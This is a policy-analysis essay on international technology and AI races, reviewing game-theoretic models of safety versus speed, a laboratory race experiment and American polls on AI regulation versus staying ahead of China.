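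The premise is more plausible for AI, since some writers think that the first country to build a machine far more intelligent than people could dominate the rest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review the arguments. Such a machine might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that stopped every missile. Sceptics reply that spies would soon copy the breakthrough, or that simple countermeasures would defeat it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think the American race with China is not worth running. But a security dilemma requires only that governments believe the advantage is large. Rendall and his co-authors warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

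The premise about intentions is partly right. Theorists of the security dilemma say that it is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attackers have the advantage. The first condition applies to NBIC technologies. A drug that keeps a pilot awake works just as well for a surgeon, and the laboratory that makes it looks the same in either case. However, governments usually know who their rivals are, even when they cannot tell what a laboratory is for. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of a new American weapon, where Britain would be unlikely to cut corners on safety to catch up but Russia might. Uncertainty about intentions therefore explains a race between adversaries much better than it explains the race among everybody that McIntosh predicts.

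His strongest argument is about verification. Satellites cannot verify a ban on genetic engineering as they did the missile treaties, because a few people can do the work in an ordinary building. Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, because nobody can count its capabilities as they would count planes, and existing tests measure them badly. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme, large as it was, stayed hidden for years.

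A rule without good inspection can still have an effect. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, arms control agreements matter even when states violate them. When the article appeared, Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists could not openly admit to working on them. A ban that forces a programme into secrecy makes it harder to recruit, publish and trade. People break nearly every law, so violations alone do not show that a rule has failed. The biological weapons ban has been dangerously violated, but it is a poor example of a rule that has no effect.

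McIntosh is inconsistent on this. In the body of the article he expects governments at best to manage the spread of the technologies and endure it, a milder prediction than the one in his summary. He also cites a survey of 30 countries in which no two had the same rules on stem cells. That is evidence against a global standard, but not against national rules.

### Haiden's ways out of anarchy

Haiden (2022), in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, blames the same problem more narrowly on rivalry between states. He thinks a country could regulate enhancement among its own citizens, since few people have the means to evade a determined regulator. But regulators would be tempted to secretly allow it, because a cleverer workforce or a hardier army would give their country an advantage. He calls the underlying condition anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any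 power above states.

In one of Haiden's examples, a group of ethicists in country A wants to sabotage its government's plan to switch off soldiers' empathy. Ethicists in country B promise to do the same. Even if both groups are honest, the ethicists in A cannot know whether those in B will succeed. If the sabotage succeeds only in A, A's people will face B's soldiers without an equivalent army. Haiden considers four solutions and rejects all but the last.

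**International institutions.** Institutions help states cooperate by spreading information, identifying cheats and bringing the same governments back to the table, so a country that cheats will later need the others' support. Haiden replies that the temptation to cheat grows with the prize, which could be large here. States also tend to join the treaties that require the least sacrifice. His example is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and was signed when substitutes already existed. He expects the countries that lead in enhancement to stay outside a treaty, and those that are behind to join in the hope of learning something.

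Haiden argues that even in a world of democracies, countries might not trust one another about enhancement. Democracies rarely if ever fight one another, but they still compete for trade. Americans worried about Japan in the 1980s although the two countries were allies. Voters who dislike war because it is costly might dislike falling behind for the same reason, and vote for whoever promised to remove the rules on enhancement.

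Shared norms might make some enhancements unthinkable, as happened with the use of nuclear weapons. Haiden accepts that such norms form, but thinks states bend them when following them would mean losing power. American officers considered using nuclear weapons in the Korean War, although a taboo against them was already forming.

Haiden thinks that only a global government could regulate enhancement effectively. He does not want anyone to impose it by force, and he thinks philosophers should encourage solidarity across borders until people want a world state. He acknowledges that such a state could become a tyranny with no foreign country to flee to, and that it might begin with a civil war.

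Haiden rejects institutions too quickly. He shows that a universal and perfectly observed treaty is unlikely, and then treats partial cooperation as worth little. But the treaties of 1963 and 1972 restrained some dangerous activities between enemies without a world state. His remedy, a world state, also needs more trust than the treaties he rejects, because a government that will not let inspectors into its laboratories is unlikely to hand over its army. McIntosh would not expect a world state to solve the problem, because he thinks anyone who tried to tame humanity would soon be competing with others who had the same idea.

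### Two countries and one constraint

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on the size of the stakes. Two countries each decide whether to accept a constraint, such as a ban on a risky line of research. If both accept, each gets 0. A country that refuses alone gains G from leading, while the other loses L from trailing. Every refusal also adds an expected harm of H to both countries, for example through accidents. If both refuse, neither gets ahead and each suffers 2H. One country's results are then:

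| | Rival accepts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | −L − H |
| Refuse | G − H | −2H |

The numbers below are purely illustrative, and H is 5 throughout.

| G | L | Accept or refuse, if the rival accepts | Accept or refuse, if the rival refuses | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 or −2 | −9 or −10 | Accept, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 10 | 0 or −2 | −15 or −10 | Do what the rival does |
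| 8 | 10 | 0 or 3 | −15 or −10 | Refuse, whatever the rival does |

With G at 8 and L at 10, both countries refuse and end up at −10, although both could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises only when the gain from leading and the loss from trailing are both greater than the harm a country's own refusal does to it. Whether AI meets these conditions is disputed, for example in the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

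In the example, fear of falling behind raises L, the loss a country expects from trailing. Suppose that the true loss is 4, but officials in both countries have come to believe it is 10. Nothing else has changed, and leading is still worth only 3. Each country should now refuse the constraint if it expects the other to refuse. More precisely, it should refuse once it thinks the probability that its rival will refuse is above (H − G) ÷ (L − G), which here is 2/7, or about 29%. If officials believed the loss was 20, this threshold would fall to about 12%. Two governments that would both prefer the constraint could then reject it because they overestimate the loss from trailing.

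If only one government exaggerates L, the constraint can survive. The other government still does best by accepting, and the frightened one will accept too if it knows that. Exaggeration does the most damage when each side also believes that the other is frightened.

Verification does not have to be perfect either. Suppose that in the worst case, with G at 8 and L at 10, a country faces a penalty of 10 if inspectors catch it refusing. If they catch refusers 40% of the time, the expected penalty is 4, which is more than the net gain of 3 from cheating on a rival that complies. Each country then does best to copy the other. At 60% the expected penalty is 6, and accepting is best whatever the rival does. The hard part is finding someone who will impose the penalty, which was Haiden's worry.

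The example is simplified, since real governments choose repeatedly and would struggle to put L and H on one scale. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls an early attempt at such a comparison. In 1942 physicists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of this. He later said he would stop only if the probability was above about three in a million, and the calculated probability was slightly lower. Polborn, an economist, thinks nobody could have known the probability that precisely.

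*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models in more detail two countries that must either pause work on superintelligence or race, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. It counts the loss from a rival's supremacy separately from the loss from an AI that escapes human control, and examines when self-interest alone would lead both countries to a moratorium.

### Enmity and the number of rivals

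*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

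Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is a slightly greater chance of disaster in the one race out of n that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. More teams and more enmity both make it larger, and it falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then matters less than skill.

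Enmity in this model is close to a fear of falling behind, and exaggerating it has the same effect as exaggerating L. With two teams and μ at 1, both teams choose full safety when enmity (e) is 0.5. If both think a rival's victory would be twice as bad, so that e is 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%.

Polborn reaches a different conclusion about the number of players. In his model any player can cause the catastrophe, and the risk depends only on the least careful one. Each of N players chooses how loosely to limit its technology. Looser limits make a player stronger, and a player with strength x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players. The exponent α measures how decisive a lead is. A country 10% stronger than its one rival wins about 52% of the time if α is 1, and about 72% if α is 10.

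A player who is more careful than the least careful one gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same limits. The player who values winning most determines how strict those limits can be. If that player values winning at π, where a catastrophe counts as −1 and losing as 0, the pressure to loosen limits is

α × (N − 1)π ÷ (N² + Nπ)

A level of caution can last only if the pressure to loosen limits is no greater than the percentage fall in the chance of survival from loosening them by 1%. The pressure depends partly on π, the value a player places on winning relative to their fear of catastrophe. When π is small, the pressure is greatest with two rivals. With π at 0.5 and α (how strongly loosening limits improves the chance of winning) at 1, it is 0.10 for two players and 0.07 for five. Polborn reasons that in a crowded contest a small extra advantage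 is less likely to change the winner. But by the same formula, a third player adds to the pressure once π is greater than 1.

Polborn then co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which presents a model with the opposite result. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and both the pace and the risk rise. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained the last result to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, by saying that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

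The three models differ in their assumptions about danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a reckless team does harm only if it wins, while in Polborn's the most reckless player endangers everyone. In the 2026 model, money spent on safety cannot be spent on speed. It is not obvious which assumption suits a contest between states. An escaped virus could harm the world whoever was ahead, which fits Polborn's model, while a machine that only the leader can build fits the other two.

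The 2026 model also complicates the constraint claim. Firms under strong competitive pressure may ask for rules, if the rules bind everyone, because a common limit lets them be safer without losing ground. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors offer this as one explanation of why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on development. They also find that restricting computing power can reduce safety when there are only a few firms, because each may spend part of any extra resources on safety.

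### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that better information intensifies a race, although it might seem likely to calm one by correcting exaggerated fears. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from their formulas when μ is 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
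| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and teams that know they are level have the most. Ignorance is safest because no team can tell whether it is weak or level. The order of the last two columns can change, because public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

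In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu and his co-authors modelled states that build a dangerous military technology and trade safety for performance. When capabilities are revealed, some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and drastically reduce safety to win. On balance, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when they are private, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the outcome. This exception probably explains much of the disagreement with the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which the highest score always wins, however small the margin.

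Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how strong it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that ruins both. Once a firm stops it cannot restart, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If the risk is high enough to matter and each firm immediately sees what the other does, the race always ends after a limited distance. If firms learn of a stop very slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops alone gives up profit without getting its rival to stop. If the news is fast but imperfect, each firm prefers to stop second, and the race runs slightly too long.

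This result qualifies McIntosh's premise about verification. Treaty inspectors must notice a violation or a halt soon enough for the other side to respond, but they do not need to see everything. Faster detection is not always better, though. If a firm suspects that its rival may never stop, the prospect of finding out quickly can lead it to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, when it would otherwise have stopped at the same time.

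### Laggards and leaders

During the Cold War, Khrushchev cut corners when the Soviet Union was behind, breaking the nuclear test moratorium, and the United States did so when it was ahead, leaving multiple warheads out of the 1972 agreement. Models of technology races also differ on whether the side that is behind or the side that is ahead cuts corners.

When each team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and his co-authors find that the weakest choose the least safety. This usually does no harm, because the strongest team wins. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level determines the risk. That level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to full safety, so a leader with a close rival chooses less safety than one with a large lead. In Polborn's equilibrium, by contrast, everyone is equally reckless.

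The laggard is more dangerous in a model by Stafford and his co-authors, set out in a preliminary draft. Two states each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may move up each period. A state can wait, use a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which again stands for enmity and is always less than 1. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so there is always some reason to be patient.

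According to the *Safety Not Guaranteed* abstract, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But if enmity is high and the laggard is not far behind, it gambles on the technology, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Stafford and his co-authors compare this to a footrace in which runners who are neck and neck have too much to lose by cheating, those far behind have given up, and the one just behind the leaders cuts across the grass. A leader who expects such a gamble may deploy the technology early to prevent it.

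In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can pause and resume development, while safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the fastest possible development. A disaster can occur only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In the cautious equilibrium, the follower always races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then waits. The follower's racing adds no risk while it stays behind, because the risk depends on the most advanced system. This assumption would not hold for a country that copies a dangerous technology without adequate safeguards.

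How much to worry about a capable country in second place depends largely on whether its mistakes can hurt anyone else. Where they can, as with a virus or a poorly controlled weapon, Stafford and his co-authors give good reasons for concern. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a laboratory race with paired volunteers and found that those who were behind made more unsafe choices.

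### When rules help and when they harm

*To Regulate or Not*, by The Anh Han and colleagues (2020), considers races in which strategies spread through a population because people copy the more successful ones. In a simplified version of their short race, an unsafe team works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses the whole prize. Two safe teams finish together and share the prize, as do two unsafe teams if they avoid a setback. A safe team that faces an unsafe one gets nothing.

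If the prize is counted per unit of time, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones when s × (1 − p) is greater than 1, where s is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work and p is the risk of a setback. A team that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose safety only if 3s × (1 − p) is less than 1. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are setback risks of 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams choose safety without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they choose speed even though they would all gain from safety, so a rule helps. Below 33%, a rule slows down work that was worth the risk.

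This calculation includes only the teams' own gains and losses. If a disaster also hurt outsiders, a rule would be justified at lower levels of risk. Han and his co-authors also found that when the final prize is far away, the profits along the way matter more, and under some conditions society would gain from more risk-taking. They warn against imposing the same rules on every race without knowing how long it will last.

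The model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for their 2026 experiment adds teams that respond to their rival's last move. When the penalty for unsafe work is low, teams that are always unsafe do best. At an intermediate penalty, the most successful teams start unsafely and then copy their rival. At the highest penalty, teams that start safely and then copy their rival do best. The result supports penalties, but it also shows that a team's first move can shape the whole race.

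Safety research can also increase the total risk of disaster. In one numerical example from Stafford and his co-authors, enmity is 0.3 and one state leads. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of disaster per attempt, both states use it throughout. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the total risk, because both states would start using the dangerous version. Further improvements would eventually lower the total risk again. This supports combining safety research with limits on use. The argument assumes that governments calculate carefully, which the missile gap gives some reason to doubt.

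*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how firms can restrain themselves without a regulator. They race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate risk they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. The simplest version assumes a constant yearly risk whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. Two level firms would then both prefer pacing to racing once that risk exceeds (1 − g) times the rate at which joint progress raises their profits, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If joint progress at full speed raised profits by 10% a year and safety moved at half speed, the threshold would be 5% a year. Faster safety research lowers the threshold, and Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, so an official who wanted restraint could try to speed up safety research or make hidden progress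 visible.

Most of these models assume that a leader wants to keep everything it knows. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) instead examines a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because each side would lose something by leaving. When the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes. The leader must also give away part of its lead, which would be hard to defend for a government that had told voters to fear falling behind.

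## Experiments and surveys: how people act and answer when a rival may get ahead

Models of technology races show what players would do if they calculated well and cared only about the stated payoffs. Researchers have tested some of these predictions by having volunteers compete for money, and pollsters have asked the public what it would give up to stay ahead of a rival.

### A race between paired volunteers

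Fernández Domingos and Han ran their 2026 experiment online. Each volunteer played a company developing a technology and competed against one other volunteer. In every round the two players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved the company forward by one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it by 1.5 steps. The Unsafe choice also earned more straight away, whatever the rival did:

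| Units earned in a round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Players could see each other's last choice, earnings, risk and progress. Every race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize.

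Choosing Unsafe development could lead to a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, though only players who won or tied faced this risk. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

These rules make a tiny lead very valuable. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, they split the prize and get 59 units each. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. The player's risk of a setback is only 10%, so they can expect about 99 units, while the rival gets about 9.

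The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Over half of the participants came from South Africa or Poland.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in 2024, before collecting the data, so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a volunteer's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But the two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, and the choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe choices.

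The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum later, after they saw that people were not behaving as their model had predicted. That group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the test statistics and the regressions agree on the direction.)

### Did falling behind cause unsafe choices?

After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. Such exploratory results are weaker evidence, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

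The firmest pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it (coefficient 0.607). Chance alone would rarely produce a pattern this strong (p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after the rival chose it.

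The evidence on race position, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In the fullest analysis, which accounts for each player's first-round choice, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Without that adjustment, the effect is smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). In a preregistered analysis that allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, both position (p = 0.064) and the rival's last move (p = 0.057) narrowly missed the threshold.

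The position effect also holds only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. On average across all situations, position made little difference.

The title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, therefore overstates the results, which fit better with people copying unsafe rivals than with people cutting corners because they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

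The experiment also did not measure fear. A player who is too far behind to win has a financial reason to choose Unsafe even without fear, because it pays more per round and carries no risk for the loser. Because every volunteer had a rival, the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to states. The volunteers decided alone, within two minutes, with small sums at stake. Governments consult advisers and legislatures, and they can lose far more, which might make them more careful or more desperate.

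Two features of the game probably matter more than the size of the payments. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an escaped virus or an uncontrolled AI would also hurt everyone else. Each player also knew exactly what the other had just done, while the American and Soviet governments did not have such knowledge of each other's biological weapons. Still, the experiment suggests that unsafe choices can spread between people who have no quarrel with each other, at least when a small lead wins the whole prize.

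### Earlier contest experiments

Economists have run laboratory races for decades, mostly to study how much people invest in research. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a well-known model of patent races. Level competitors invested more near the end of the race, but leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind. The size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effects, and Zizzo concluded that the theory had only limited support.

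Later experiments suggest that people who fall behind tend to try less. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, found that stronger competition made level players invest more and lagging players invest less, especially when the race was short. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players tried hardest when level and least when behind.

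These results are compatible with those of the 2026 race. Investment costs money, so a player who expects to lose can save by investing less. In the 2026 race the Unsafe choice earned extra money, so it suited discouraged players as well as determined ones. A laggard in a real technology race might likewise spend less on research and take less care.

### What Americans would trade for speed

Most Americans say they want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) surveyed 2,000 people, and 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. The same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), 75% were concerned that China would develop more advanced AI than the United States, down from 78% a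 year earlier.

People can worry about a rival and still want rules, so the useful polls are those that make them choose between staying ahead and having rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 national survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group as well as a pollster, reports on 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. TIME covered an earlier poll by the institute, from 2024.

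*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll in which Change Research, a polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters about losing the lead to China. In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, another advocacy pollster, asked people about limits on AI before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership.

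| Poll | What people weighed against rules or caution | Chose rules or caution | Chose speed or opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| TIME, 2024 | Being the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% in each party | – |
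| Swartz, April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead in AI to China | A majority | – |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Rapid development in the United States | 66% | 19% |
| The same people, after considering the threat from China | Rapid development by Americans | 50% | 33% |

More people chose rules than speed in every poll, including those that mentioned a rival. In the poll that asked twice, support for limits fell by 16 points after people had thought about China, though half still preferred limits. This fall is the most direct evidence for the constraint claim, but the poll had no control group, and some people may have changed their answer simply because they thought the pollster expected them to when the question was repeated.

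Older Americans care more than younger ones about both AI leadership and rules, although the constraint claim also implies that the groups who care most about leading should care least about rules. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, found that 56% of people aged 65 or over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, against 26% of those under 30. In the Fox News poll, 88% of the older group and 66% of the younger one put protecting the public ahead of innovation.

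Differences by party fit the claim slightly better. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important, a gap of 20 points. In the Fox News poll, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats put protecting the public first, a gap of only 6 points. These comparisons are between groups in separate surveys, so they do not show how any one person connects the two issues.

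The party figures also bear on the coalition claim, because Democrats and Republicans agree more about rules than about leading. If fear of a rival united people, we would expect the reverse. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. However, people can easily agree on an off switch when nobody has said how it would work or what it would cost.

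China and the United States, the countries most often described as racing, also have some of the strongest public support for regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found the most agreement that AI requires regulation in China, Britain and the United States, and the least in South Africa and India. In a survey of elite Chinese students published by the Jamestown Foundation in 2024, 85% thought that their government should regulate AI. Neither result shows that rivalry increases support for rules, because people in these countries may also know more about AI. But if a simple version of the constraint claim were true, we would expect support there to be weaker.

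### How wording changes the answers

Small differences in a survey question can change which country people say is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% chose the United States, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. The London firm Public First also polled Americans in 2026, and Futurism reported that 51% thought the United States was ahead, 24% thought China was and 25% said they did not know. Those figures add up to 100%, so Public First does not seem to have offered "about equal" as an answer.

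The samples and question wording also differed, so the missing option is probably only part of the explanation. An official could cite Pew to show that Americans think they are behind, or Public First to show that they think they lead. Opinion abroad was clearer. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, most people in 11 of the 15 countries that Public First polled put China ahead.

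Support for a rule depends on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% wanted the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules, support for the ban fell to 38%. The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was highest when the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation at all, an option few officials propose. It was lowest when the institute simply asked whether the government should test the most capable models for national security.

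How a poll describes each option can also decide the result. In the 2024 poll that TIME covered, the "careful controlled approach" meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so people who feared China had a reason to choose caution. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules without saying which ones, and the word suggests that adequate rules already exist.

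People who are asked how to stay ahead of a rival can also favour rules. In January 2025, a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2025) asked which measures people preferred for keeping a lead over China. Export controls and security requirements got 45%, subsidies with less regulation got 25%, and 30% were not sure. Export controls are also rules, since they limit what American companies may sell, but they are aimed at slowing China down.

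Polls that don't present a trade-off tend to find the most demand for rules and provide the least evidence about the constraint claim. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a randomly sampled panel and found that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. In an earlier wave, 43% expected AI to have a negative effect on "U.S. competition with China" and 5% expected a positive one. Those answers are hard to interpret because a respondent who expected a negative effect could have meant either that China would win or that the two countries would become more hostile.

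### Experiments that mention a foreign rival

Random assignment solves part of the problem with wording. If researchers randomly choose who reads about a rival and then ask everyone the same question, any large difference between the two groups' answers probably comes from the text about the rival. Few researchers have done this for technology rules.

The clearest result concerns antitrust law, which Congress loosened for joint research in 1984 during the alarm about Japan. *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy* reports a survey of 2,843 Americans in the summer of 2020. Some respondents were told that, according to some people, antitrust laws limit the size of American companies and put them "at a disadvantage relative to foreign companies." Support for strengthening the laws was 58.7% without this argument and 48.5% with it. An argument that the same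 laws make the economy more efficient had no effect.

The researchers expected the argument about foreign competition to work best on strongly nationalistic people but found no clear difference, which suggests that people with ordinary views can react to it too. A ten-point fall is a large effect for a single sentence. However, this was an economic rule, like the 1984 act, and people may be less willing to give up a safety rule.

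In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded some internet users in China of the competition with the United States over AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology firms. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education. The reminders also strengthened the belief that Chinese firms need data to compete in AI. According to the study's registration, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, the researchers planned a sample of 2,400. Willingness to share data and opposition to privacy laws both involve accepting less protection for the sake of national success, though they are not the same. Participants said what they would do but did not hand over any data.

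GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an American experiment, published in 2019, that points the other way. Every participant first read that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read an article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China, which did little to change their views. Others read a warning, quoting Elon Musk, that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. Their agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27%. A similar warning that quoted Stephen Hawking on AI for the common good had little effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or the exact words.

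The appeal to stay ahead may have failed because the control group had also read about the race. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding nationalism to a warning that everyone had read. People also did not treat competition and cooperation as opposites. Support for more military investment was almost unrelated to support for working with China, which could include common safety standards.

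In a more recent experiment by Cheng (2026), warnings about a technological threat from abroad made people feel less positive towards the foreign AI system, but Cheng did not measure support for rules. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would mention China to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone about the same AI safety rule, such as compulsory testing before release.

### Why support for rules may not bind officials

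Voters can tell a pollster that safety should come first without giving up a job or paying higher prices. Many also want both stricter rules and an American lead. In March 2025 Change Research found majorities for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and also for keeping the American lead and slowing China down. A politician can therefore pursue the lead, neglect the rules, and truthfully say that most voters wanted to keep the lead.

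Concern about a rival does not lead to one clear policy. In a Reagan Institute survey, three-quarters of respondents were concerned about China overtaking the United States in AI. Yet 48% of respondents supported and 44% opposed a trade deal that would make it easier to sell China advanced technology with possible military uses, in exchange for minerals and farm sales. Officials have a lot of freedom when the public is worried but divided over what to do.

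Officials also face different incentives from the people who take part in experiments and surveys. Fear of blame kept Kennedy's government buying missiles, and an official who approves a safety rule today could likewise be blamed for a lost lead, while an accident the rule prevented would never make the news. Companies that dislike a rule also have more time and money to fight it than the average voter has to defend it.

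*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that fear of falling behind has become a powerful political argument against AI regulation in both American parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". According to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), in September 2026 President Trump wrote on social media "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and rejected global controls on AI in a speech at the United Nations, although a large majority of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported more regulation.

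Few surveys have let officials answer anonymously. Polls of voters are a poor substitute, because officials may have secret information about a rival and are held responsible for the result.

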